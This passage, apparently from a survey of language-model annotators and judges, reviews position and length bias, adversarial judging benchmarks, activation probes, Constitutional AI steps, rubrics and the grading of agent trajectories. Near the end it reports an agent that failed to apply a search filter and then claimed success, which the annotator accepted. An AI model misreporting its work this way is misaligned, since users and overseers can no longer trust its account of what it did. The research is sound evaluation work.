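Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 annotators on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 human-labeled comparisons. They defined the bias as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. If an annotator never calls a tie, a value of 0.192 means that it picked the same slot in both orders on at least 38% of pairs. Small and cheap models generally had the highest values, but GPT-5.4 had 0.083 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini only 0.013. A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because an annotator that favors the first slot on some pairs and the second on others can have a value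 near zero.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias, because an annotator that always picks the response shown first would be perfectly repeatable. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a position bias above 0.10 but scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

Telling the annotator to ignore the order of the responses does not reliably help. Zeng and colleagues tested a set of rules that included this instruction. On their hardest pairs, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 54% to 61% for ChatGPT and from 89% to 91% for GPT-4, but fell by two to three points for PaLM 2, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and Falcon. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as draws, which doubles the number of calls. This cancels position bias but does not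 correct other errors in the verdicts.

### Length bias

An annotator model that does not follow the criteria can still have a bias toward long answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers that one small model had written to the same creative prompt, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. They presented each pair in both orders and counted contradictory choices as draws. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it.

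The researchers note that the longer answers may have been better, so this result is not yet evidence of bias. They then compared the models with the human labels in Anthropic's preference data. People tended to favor longer answers there too, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored them more strongly. Both models usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer answer, but agreement was low when people had preferred the shorter one, because the models still chose the longer one. On a measure of this gap in agreement, where zero means that length makes no difference, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

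Comparing an annotator with people in this way is more useful than counting how often it picks the longer answer. If people prefer long answers on a task, an annotator that prefers them equally often is working as intended. A preference for length does damage when the criteria favor the shorter answer, as in the Moon example, where brevity breaks ties.

The size of length bias in current models is less clear. Norman and colleagues found hardly any in their 21 annotators, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. But *PRIMEAPE*, which compares 12 annotators with people in several languages, found more. On four of its five criteria, at least 10 of the 12 annotators favored the longer response more than people did, and on the fifth, 7 did. On average, the annotators chose the longer response in 57–71% of pairs, depending on the criterion.

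*PRIMEAPE* compared the annotators' preference for length with people's on each criterion, whereas Norman and colleagues used a single rubric and did not make that comparison. The *PRIMEAPE* result is closer to what developers of a preference pipeline need to know. They can run the same check on a few hundred human-labeled pairs by separating the pairs where people chose the longer response from those where they chose the shorter one, then comparing how often the annotator model agrees with people in each group.

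### LLMBar: when the better-looking answer is wrong

In ordinary pairs, the longer and more polished response is often also better by the stated criteria, so an annotator that judges on looks can score well. Zeng and colleagues built the LLMBar benchmark to separate looks from one criterion, whether a response does what the user asked. In each of its 419 pairs, only one response follows the user's instruction.

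A hundred of the pairs come from existing preference data, after the researchers removed or repaired those without a clear answer. The other 319 are adversarial: the researchers chose wrong responses that look attractive. For the largest group, they took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar one. The right response was a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and the wrong one was a stronger source's answer to the similar instruction. Other wrong responses came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and the researchers made some pairs by hand. In one of the handmade pairs, the right response is a plan for an eco-friendly alternative to plastic bottles, and the wrong one is a more polished plan for building a time machine.

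For most of these candidates, the researchers then collected eight verdicts from ChatGPT, using four prompts with the responses in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. The set is therefore harder for ChatGPT, and probably for models like it, than a random sample of such pairs would be. It is not hard for people, since two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs, compared with 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench.

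The table shows label agreement on the ordinary pairs with a plain prompt, and on the adversarial pairs with and without added rules. The most important rule was for the annotator to consider whether a response carries out the instruction before considering its helpfulness, level of detail and so on.

| Annotator | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs | Adversarial pairs, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
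| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 80.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 65.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0% | 32.6% | 37.1% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% | 30.6% |

When the prompt asked only for the better output, preferring polish could be a defensible reading of "better". It was not defensible once the rules stated the criterion and its priority, yet LLaMA-2-70B-Chat still chose the wrong response on 63% of pairs. The rules helped GPT-4 most, although it was already the most accurate annotator without them. Clearer criteria are therefore worth trying with a fairly capable annotator, but they may do little for a weak one.

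Asking in both orders and dropping the verdicts that changed would have lowered LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's agreement on the adversarial pairs from 33% to 27%. With the plain prompt, the model kept its verdict after a swap on 75% of these pairs, and by the formula above, it was right on only 27% of those. Position bias had hidden part of this worse bias by mixing in random labels, which are right about half the time.

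These annotators are from 2023, and an adversarial set exaggerates how often appearance and the criteria conflict. An annotator with 33% agreement on it may still give useful labels on ordinary data, as the first column shows. But preference training moves the policy's responses away from ordinary data. If the labels reward polish whenever it conflicts with the instruction, training encourages the policy to produce more responses that are polished but don't follow the instruction.

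### Reading the annotator's activations

An annotator that prefers the time machine may fail to detect that the plan is impossible, or it may detect this in some form but give a verdict that does not depend on it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tried to separate these cases by looking inside 64 open-weight annotators. Their main test covered 50 language models, from 0.36 billion parameters to a few tens of billions. They read each verdict from the model's final probabilities for the allowed labels, so unreadable output did not affect the results.

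On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the models' verdicts were right 48.3% of the time on average with the responses in one order. Averaging over both orders lowered the figure to 45.6%, for the same reason as with LLaMA-2. Nearly three-quarters of the models were below chance, although the median model was right on 89% of the easy pairs. The weakness that Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 was still common among much newer open-weight models.

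Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained probes, which are small classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They trained each probe to predict the human label from the annotator's activations just before its verdict. They did not change the annotator itself. On pairs not used in training, the probes were right 84.6% of the time, averaged over the 50 models.

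The obvious objection is that the right answer in LLMBar is usually the shorter one, and a probe could simply have learned that. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. The researchers ran several controls:

- They removed whatever nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could predict from the activations, and trained the probe on the rest. It still reached 68.6%.
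- They repeated this with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing to learn. The probe fell to 50.7%.
- They tested on a subset in which length was balanced. The probe was right 68.4% of the time and the verdicts 48.2%.

Removing length and similar cues therefore eliminates roughly half of the probe's lead over the verdicts. The resulting 68.6% is a fairer measure than 84.6% of what the activations contain about the content, and it is still 23 points above the verdicts.

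The advantage also depends heavily on the data. The researchers repeated the test on seven more sets of preference pairs and measured how well length alone predicted the human label on each. These are averages over the 50 models:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
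| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Where response length barely predicts the human label, the probe adds little or nothing to verdicts averaged over both orders. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, the probe did slightly worse than the verdicts. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a response is objectively correct in areas such as mathematics and coding, both did only slightly better than chance.

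Probing also had no advantage on two sets in Indian languages, where annotators scored one response at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a single response leaves no position or length difference to mislead the annotator. But the models' scores had almost no correlation with the human scores on either set (−0.006 and 0.013). An annotator that can't judge such texts at all would produce the same result, so this test is weak evidence about why the probe had no advantage. Each set also had only 80 human scores, which is few for training a probe.

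Further experiments changed the activations while the models ran. Position bias depended partly on a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Switching off the most important ones reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Length bias corresponded to a direction in the activations, and removing that direction removed the bias. But agreement with people stayed the same, when it should have risen if length bias had been the only thing preventing correct judgments from determining the verdict.

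### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Mukherjee and Sitaram show that one can predict the human label from the annotators' activations, and that changing activations changes verdicts. They don't claim this proves that the annotators knew the right answer and failed to give it. The models may not use the information that the probe found when they judge a pair, or may not represent it as a reason to prefer one response.

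The probe learned from human labels, while the annotator had only the prompt. A language model's activations contain a great deal of information about any text, including its topic, tone and likely author, and a probe can learn from hundreds of labeled examples which of these matters on a given benchmark. On this reading, the annotator already had the relevant information but did not connect it to the stated criterion. The wrong verdicts would then be criterion failures in the strict sense, which is probably the strongest conclusion the probe results can support.

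Even this may be too generous for LLMBar. In the benchmark's largest group of adversarial pairs, a weak model wrote the right response and a stronger source wrote the wrong one. A probe could learn to recognize the weaker writer without detecting whether either response follows the instruction. Removing nine surface features might not remove every trace of the writer. Consistent with this, a probe trained on LLMBar did not transfer to RewardBench 2, where using it lowered accuracy by 29 points. A probe that had learned to identify the better response in general should have transferred better.

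Behavior gives stronger evidence that a model has an ability its labels don't show. LLaMA-7B's replies differed in harmfulness when it had a cue to follow, so it had some grasp of the difference that its labels missed. GPT-4 gained almost eight points on LLMBar from a few sentences of rules, which can't have taught it anything about the responses. Both models had the ability, but the annotation prompt didn't bring it out. On JudgeBench, by contrast, neither the verdicts nor the probes did much better than guessing, so the smaller open-weight models probably could not tell which solutions were correct.

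A developer needs another annotator if the knowledge is missing, because rewording the prompt won't supply it. When the annotator has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt is the easiest thing to try. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a prompt that told six annotators to ignore length and position. It raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 56.8% to 61.7%. A probe trained on 256 human labels per benchmark reached 68.2%, with nearly all of its advantage on LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

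A probe's labels can also be better to train on than the annotator's verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on adversarial LLMBar pairs, then tested how often it favored the right response on 80 held-out pairs. It did so 46% of the time when trained on a 7-billion-parameter annotator's verdicts, 79% with the probe's labels and 83% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, where training on the verdicts already brought a policy above 90%, the probe's labels added at most three points.

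A probe needs human labels from the same kind of data it will label, and access to the annotator's activations, which hosted models do not normally provide. It therefore mainly suits developers who run an open-weight annotator and can collect a few hundred human labels. They can use the same labels to check whether length alone predicts people's choices. If length doesn't predict them, Mukherjee and Sitaram's results suggest that asking the annotator about each pair in both orders will work about as well as a probe.

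## Annotation in several steps, and of work with several steps

Picking the better of two responses is a single step. Some pipelines ask a model to do several, such as criticizing an answer, rewriting it and then comparing two rewrites. Others ask it to judge work that has many steps, such as a long calculation or an agent's session on a website. Both give the model more chances to make mistakes. Developers can simplify the annotation procedure, but they can't simplify the work being judged.

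### The Constitutional AI procedure

Bai and colleagues' procedure has four steps: respond, critique, revise and compare. In one of their examples, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and a model trained to be helpful but not harmless recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. Next, they prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking. A program can repeat the critique and revision because the new version has the same form as the original answer. The researchers collected four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt and drew a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, sampled pairs of answers from it, and had an annotator compare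 the answers in each pair.

Only the comparison produces preference labels. A bad critique or revision worsens the text that the policy learns to imitate before preference training starts.

Bai and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, or the reverse. A parser would not catch this error, because critiques and revisions are both ordinary paragraphs. If the misplaced critiques stayed in the data, they would teach the policy to respond to users by criticizing an answer the users had never seen. The researchers addressed the problem by adding worked examples of critiques and revisions to the prompt, all in the same format.

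Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models' revisions became more harmful, as measured by a reward model, while those of large models hardly changed. An extra step can therefore help a weak model, even though the model may make mistakes in it.

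### How step failures add up

If an annotator follows each of k steps independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability p^k. At 95% per step, it follows all five steps of a five-step task 77% of the time, and at 80% per step, only 33% of the time. To follow all five steps 90% of the time, it would need about 98% per step.

This model can be accurate. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had annotators check reports against a list of yes/no questions and pass a report only if every answer was yes. Across 12 versions of the list, the product of the individual questions' pass rates was within 2 points of the share of correct reports that passed. The researchers multiplied the rates separately for each test environment, so differences in difficulty between environments could not distort the result.

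When difficulty varies between items, p^k is too low. Suppose the annotator never fails on half the items, and follows each step 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is 80% per step, but it completes all five steps on 54% of items instead of the 33% that p^k gives. The formula can also be too high, if p comes from tests of one step at a time and the annotator does worse when a single prompt lists five instructions.

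A later step can also make up for a bad earlier one, as when a model writes a good revision after a poor critique, and skipping a step may not change the verdict. The formula therefore estimates how often the annotator follows the procedure as written, and label agreement may be higher or lower than that.

### The procedure on small models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it answer harmful questions and critique and revise its answers. Zhang then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. For the comparison step, GPT-4o labeled about 6,000 pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers. Zhang dropped the 3% for which GPT-4o gave no preference and trained the model on most of the rest with DPO.

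The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of about 41%. The model also became less helpful. Its average score on MT-Bench, used here to test two-turn conversations, fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of ten. The score fell by 0.2 points in the first turn and by one point in the second.

Zhang also saw what the paper calls model collapse, in which the model ended an answer by repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang traced this to the revisions in the training data, many of which contained repeated emojis. Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like reasoning and mathematical ability, is an emergent property, meaning that it appears only in larger models.

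The experiment tested only one size of model, so it cannot establish this. Faulty training data is a simpler explanation for the repeated endings, and removing the emojis and training the same model again would test it. Zhang recommends such cleaning but left it to later work. Size may still have mattered indirectly, since a larger model might have written cleaner revisions, but even then an 8-billion-parameter model may need only a filter.

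Differences in the fine-tuning data could explain the lost helpfulness. Bai and colleagues mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep their model helpful, whereas Zhang describes fine-tuning only on revised answers to harmful questions. Large models can also pick up stock phrases. When Bai and colleagues trained their large model for too long, its responses to most harmful prompts included "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

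The result concerns a small model's critiques and revisions, which worked fairly well on harmlessness. It isn't evidence about preference labels from a weak model, because the labels came from GPT-4o.

Models of similar size can fail at different steps. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 90 harmful requests, critique their answers and rewrite them. Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model built on it, R1-Llama, removed the most harm. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved less, mainly because their critiques failed to identify the harm. Some even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 failed, its critique had often identified the problem, but its rewrite added warnings and left the harmful content in place.

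These failures need different remedies. A clearer question about harm might help Gemma and Qwen, while Llama 3.1 needs a firmer instruction to refuse or a check on the final text. A developer who looks only at the final answers can't tell which remedy a model needs.

The comparison has a serious confounder. Before the test, Chacón Menke and Tan modified all four models to stop them from refusing requests, so that any improvement would come from the critique. The modification hardly changed the Llama models' scores on other tests, but it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday morality from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. The modified Qwen2.5 almost always answered no when asked whether a situation was wrong. It could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions about safety, so it had kept at least some of the knowledge but failed to apply it on the morality test.

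R1-Llama did best at removing harm even though it scored lower than the modified Gemma on general knowledge (55.7% versus 71.2%) and on most of the safety tests. Neither size nor knowledge explains that ranking. The researchers think reasoning before answering may have helped R1-Llama.

### Plain and elaborate annotation prompts

If extra steps bring extra failures, a simpler annotation prompt may produce better labels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIR* by training the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, on labels from six different prompts. The annotator was always Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a weak model. It rated four responses to each instruction from 0 to 9, one or two at a time, and the researchers built preference pairs from the scores. When the prompt showed two responses, they averaged the scores over both orders to reduce position bias. Every run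 used the same instructions and the same number of pairs.

| Annotation prompt | LiveBench | ArenaHard | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.3 | 13.8 | 34.03 |
| One response, plain | 26.4 | 33.8 | 43.45 |
| Two responses, plain | 24.8 | 31.9 | 41.47 |
| Two, with general guidelines | 23.5 | 31.8 | 41.30 |
| Two, with an explanation | 23.8 | 32.7 | 41.75 |
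| Two, with guidelines and explanation | 22.9 | 31.9 | 41.23 |
| Two, with detailed guidelines and explanation | 23.8 | 29.6 | 40.33 |

All six sets of labels improved the policy by at least 6 points on average. The prompt that simply asked for a score for one response did best, and the most elaborate prompt did worst. Guidelines and explanations made too little difference for the order of the prompts ranked in between to mean much. On LiveBench, every elaborate prompt left the policy slightly worse than before preference training.

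He and colleagues suggest that showing two responses overloads the prompt and that detailed guidelines, which language models had written for each task, narrow the annotator's view. They did not test these suggestions separately. The different prompts may also have led to different pairs, since a pair needs two different scores. Because the researchers added guidelines and explanations only when the prompt showed two responses, the results do not show whether these additions would help an annotator that scores one response at a time.

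*Judge Anything* (2025), a study of annotators for images, audio and video, found that checklists generally helped annotators score a single response but did not help them compare two, and sometimes made the comparisons worse. When comparing, the annotators tended to rely on their overall impression. A checklist can also mislead an annotator. One that was meant to check a picture of a gun for harmful content led Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat the gun itself as harmful.

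Simpler scoring also worked better in the *AIR* experiments. The policy did better when the annotator gave its single most likely score than when the researchers averaged five sampled scores (by 1.9 points) or weighted all ten scores by their probabilities (by 1.4 points). For a capable annotator and general-purpose data, a developer should therefore start with the plain prompt and add to it only if agreement with human labels rises. This advice may not apply to unusual criteria, which can't be inferred from a plain prompt.

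### Splitting a judgment into yes/no questions

To keep detailed criteria without giving the annotator a long procedure, a developer can have a program run the steps. The program sends the annotator one short question per call and combines the answers. Because the annotator never receives the whole list, it can't skip or merge steps.

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) split annotation into steps for models that answer questions about images. A language model first divided each response into separate factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20," and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. An open-weight annotator then received the image and each question, and gave probabilities for "yes" and "no". The program counted the claims for which "no" was more likely and marked the response with fewer of them as preferred.

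The researchers compared this with asking the annotator for one overall score using a long prompt with several criteria. They had people check the resulting pairs. They then trained a policy on each set of labels and measured how many of each policy's image descriptions mentioned objects that weren't there.

| Source of labels | Human agreement | Descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
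| 34-billion-parameter annotator, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 34-billion-parameter annotator, yes/no questions | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 12-billion-parameter annotator, yes/no questions | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, an existing dataset | 92.3% | 37.9% |

The smaller annotator did far better with yes/no questions than the larger one did with an overall score. Before training, 54.5% of the policy's descriptions contained invented objects, and training on the overall-score labels barely reduced that share.

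The agreement figures use a looser standard than label agreement elsewhere, because Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if people found the preferred response better *or equally good*. Random labels would therefore score above 50%, and 66.7% may be close to chance. The comparison also changed both the question format and the criteria. The overall score covered several criteria, while the yes/no questions covered only factual accuracy, which the tests also measured, so some of the gain may come from the narrower criterion.

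Much depends on how the program combines the answers, because errors compound if it requires every answer to be yes, but many cancel if it counts the answers instead. Suppose two responses make ten claims each. All of A's are true, and three of B's are false. The annotator rejects a false claim 80% of the time and a true one 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If a response passes only when the annotator accepts every claim, A passes just 35% of the time (0.9^10), and most pairs get no label because both responses fail. If the program counts rejected claims, A wins 87% of the time, the two tie 9% of the time, and B wins 4% of the time. After dropping the ties, 96% of the labels are right, whereas the annotator is right about only 80% to 90% of individual claims.

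Counting errors favors responses that make fewer claims, because they have fewer chances to be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore removed pairs in which the preferred response was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. Their method also ignores opinions and counts trivial and serious errors equally, so it suits accuracy better than tone or helpfulness.

For such qualities, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that the annotator checks one by one. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, a set of tests in Brazilian Portuguese, argue that giving an overall score requires a strong annotator, because the annotator has to weigh many qualities at once, and that separate yes/no verdicts avoid this. They build on the method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), which repeatedly splits broad criteria into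 narrower ones and removes those that overlap or conflict. Its annotation prompt allows only YES or NO and forbids the annotator to use outside knowledge, so a criterion such as "states the correct year" is useless unless it gives the year. The person or model that writes the rubric is therefore responsible for the facts.

Rubrics make annotators more consistent with one another. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open questions in biomedicine, the rank correlation between annotators' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed checklist for each question replaced free scoring. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, three Claude models of different strength scored correct reports from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a pass. The smallest, Haiku, passed 12.5% of the reports, Sonnet passed 56.2% and Opus passed 79.2%. When the models used a checklist that the researchers wrote by hand, each passed at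 least 95.8%.

However, annotators can agree with one another and all be wrong. In the same study, annotators using a model-generated checklist agreed with one another but passed between 0% and 4.2% of the correct reports. The checklist required things a correct report did not need. *OpenBioRQ* likewise compared annotators only with each other, not with human experts. A weaker annotator may be good enough for yes/no questions, but the quality of the labels then depends heavily on the questions.

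### Finding the first wrong step in a solution

Annotators also have to judge work with several steps, where a correct final answer is a poor guide to whether the steps are correct. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had mathematicians look for the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level problems contained a wrong step. Preference labels that depend only on the final answer would reward this flawed reasoning.

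The researchers then asked language models to name the first wrong step in each solution or say that there was none. They scored each model separately on flawed and flawless solutions and took the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either is low. A model that approves every solution therefore scores 0, even though it is right about all the flawless ones. Each open-weight model judged each solution eight times, and its most common answer counted.

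| Annotator | Grade-school problems | Hardest problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Current models are far better at mathematics than these, which date from 2024, but the pattern in the 2024 results is still informative. The best open-weight general models matched GPT-4o, and QwQ, a reasoning model, beat general models twice its size. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did badly even on grade-school problems.

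Lack of mathematical knowledge can't be the whole reason. Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, did worse than the general model at both 7 and 72 billion parameters. Presumably it had learned to solve problems and was less able to follow other instructions about them. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter math model into a scorer, using human labels for individual steps, its average rose from 19.9 to 56.5.

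In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model label preferences between single steps of a solution. At each step, the model writes six candidates and compares them with one another. The candidate that wins most often becomes the next step and forms a preference pair with the one that wins least often. DPO then trains the same model on these pairs.

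Given three worked examples, a 7-billion-parameter base model picked the better of two steps 57.2% of the time, and a 72-billion-parameter one did so 73.4% of the time. Fine-tuning both models on about 4,200 comparisons with explanations by OpenAI's o1, along with about 29,000 worked solutions, raised their accuracy to 92.8% and 95.6%. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. A trained scorer and o1 had agreed on the answer to every test pair, so the percentages measure agreement with those two models, not with people.

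Each model trained on its own labels for three rounds, which raised the smaller model's average on six mathematics tests from 51.3% to 55.7% and the larger model's from 55.9% to 60.6%. A version that scored whole solutions gained 1.2 points at the smaller size and lost 1.3 at the larger. Two of the six tests are short exams in which one question is worth 2.5 or 3.3 points, so the averages are noisy. The gains also depended on o1's comparisons. Without them, the smaller model's labels would have been only slightly better than guesses.

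In the same paper, GPT-4o agreed with human judgments 88% of the time when comparing two steps, but only 32% when scoring whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues changed both whether GPT-4o compared or scored and how much work it judged, so the result does not show that comparing is better than scoring, though it seems to contradict *AIR* on this point. A score from 0 to 9 may suit a chat response, where quality varies by degrees, better than a long proof, where one error invalidates everything after it.

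### Judging what agents do

An agent's trajectory is the record of its actions, their results and often its reasoning. It is usually harder to judge than a written solution because some of the evidence is outside the text, on a web page or in a database.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites and had experts mark whether each one succeeded. It measured the precision of model annotators, the share of trajectories they marked as successful that experts also marked as successful. None exceeded 70%. GPT-4o reached 69.8%, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 67.7% and Qwen2.5-VL 64.3%, while the closed but smaller GPT-4o mini reached 61.5% with the same kind of input. If a pipeline trained on the trajectories these annotators approve, at least 30% of its training trajectories would be failures.

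The researchers read through GPT-4o's mistakes and found that in several cases it had accepted the agent's own account. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the annotator repeated the claim. In another case, the task was to *buy* the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, but the annotator reported a purchase. That is a criterion failure, since the prompt asked whether the agent had achieved the user's goal.

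A program that checks the result is less likely to accept a failed attempt but may be too strict. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8%, but they recognized only 55.9% of the successful trajectories. One rule rejected a full sentence naming the right national park because it accepted only the park's name.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asks for a label on every step. People labeled the 8,509 steps in its 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The table shows how often annotators gave a step the right label and how often they identified the first wrong step, averaged over four kinds of task.

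| Annotator | Step labels | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct (2507) | 58.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that open models lag behind proprietary ones, but they counted Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as proprietary because they used them through an API. Both have open weights, and Kimi did better than every version of GPT-5.2 in the test. The models that lagged were smaller or older. Age made a large difference, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

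From the shares of correct steps that the researchers report for each kind of task, one can estimate that an annotator that marked every step correct would score about 58% on step labels. Several of the small models scored about that or less, so although they may notice some errors, their scores alone are no evidence that they do. The score for the first wrong step also overstates how well annotators find errors, because an annotator that marks no errors gets credit for every trajectory without one. The researchers found that even the best models called steps correct too often, and that neutral steps were the hardest to label.

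Finding the exact step where an agent went wrong is much harder than reaching a broad verdict. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) studied failures in teams of agents. On one set, averaging between five and six agents per trajectory, GPT-4o named the agent responsible 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time. *FALAT* (2026) reports that small models working alone almost never found the step, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 38.8% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 18.9% of hand-crafted ones.

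Some of these misses may be disagreements about numbering. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found that annotators were often off by exactly one step. The human labels marked the decision that caused an error, while some models may have marked the result that revealed it. A model can also name the right step by luck. In early tests for *TrajAD* (2026), models scored about 71.5% on naming the step but often hadn't identified what was wrong there. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore accepts a critique of a mathematical solution only if it also leads to a correct solution.

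### Length, missing expertise or ignored instructions

Length alone does not explain the errors. The longest trajectories in *AgentProcessBench*, which come from customer-service conversations, average about 14 steps, yet Gemini 3 Flash labeled 83.4% of their steps correctly. It did slightly worse on GAIA, a set of research questions whose trajectories average six to seven steps. Most small models also scored higher on the longer conversations, but this may be because those contain more correct steps. Neither comparison is much evidence about trajectories with hundreds of steps.

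Expertise matters for annotating mathematics. Llama 3.3 70B's score in *ProcessBench* fell from 82.9 on grade-school problems to 43.0 on the hardest set, while the average solution grew only from about five steps to about eight. Even people with doctoral-level training hesitated over the hardest problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. But a lack of expertise doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.9 on the grade-school set, or why GPT-4o overlooked the word "buy".

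Fan and colleagues tested the rule about steps that depend on a mistake. They used annotators' step labels, made with and without the rule, to choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question. Removing the rule lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. They infer that the rule helps only annotators that can reliably trace an error's consequences. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, in which the rise would be two questions and the largest fall seven, so the benefit to the stronger annotators is better established than the harm to the weaker one.

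Splitting the task also helps here. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that checking a trajectory claim by claim located errors better than giving a model the whole record at once. *FALAT* follows the dependencies between steps to find the source of a failure. It located the right step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. Both methods give the annotator less to keep track of in each call, but *FALAT* still picked the wrong step in most trajectories.

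A developer can find out which problem an annotator has by testing it on a few hundred human-labeled steps and changing one thing at a time. If accuracy rises when the program shows the annotator only the step in question and the few before it, the original input was too long. If a reference solution helps, the annotator lacked expertise. If accuracy rises with a simpler labeling rule, measured against new human labels made under that rule, the annotator could not follow the original instructions.

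## Labels obtained without an annotation prompt

A model that can't follow an annotation prompt may still supply useful labels without one. Developers can train it to output a score, compare the probabilities it gives to a piece of text, or note which of two models wrote a response. These methods differ mainly in where they get their criteria for judging responses.

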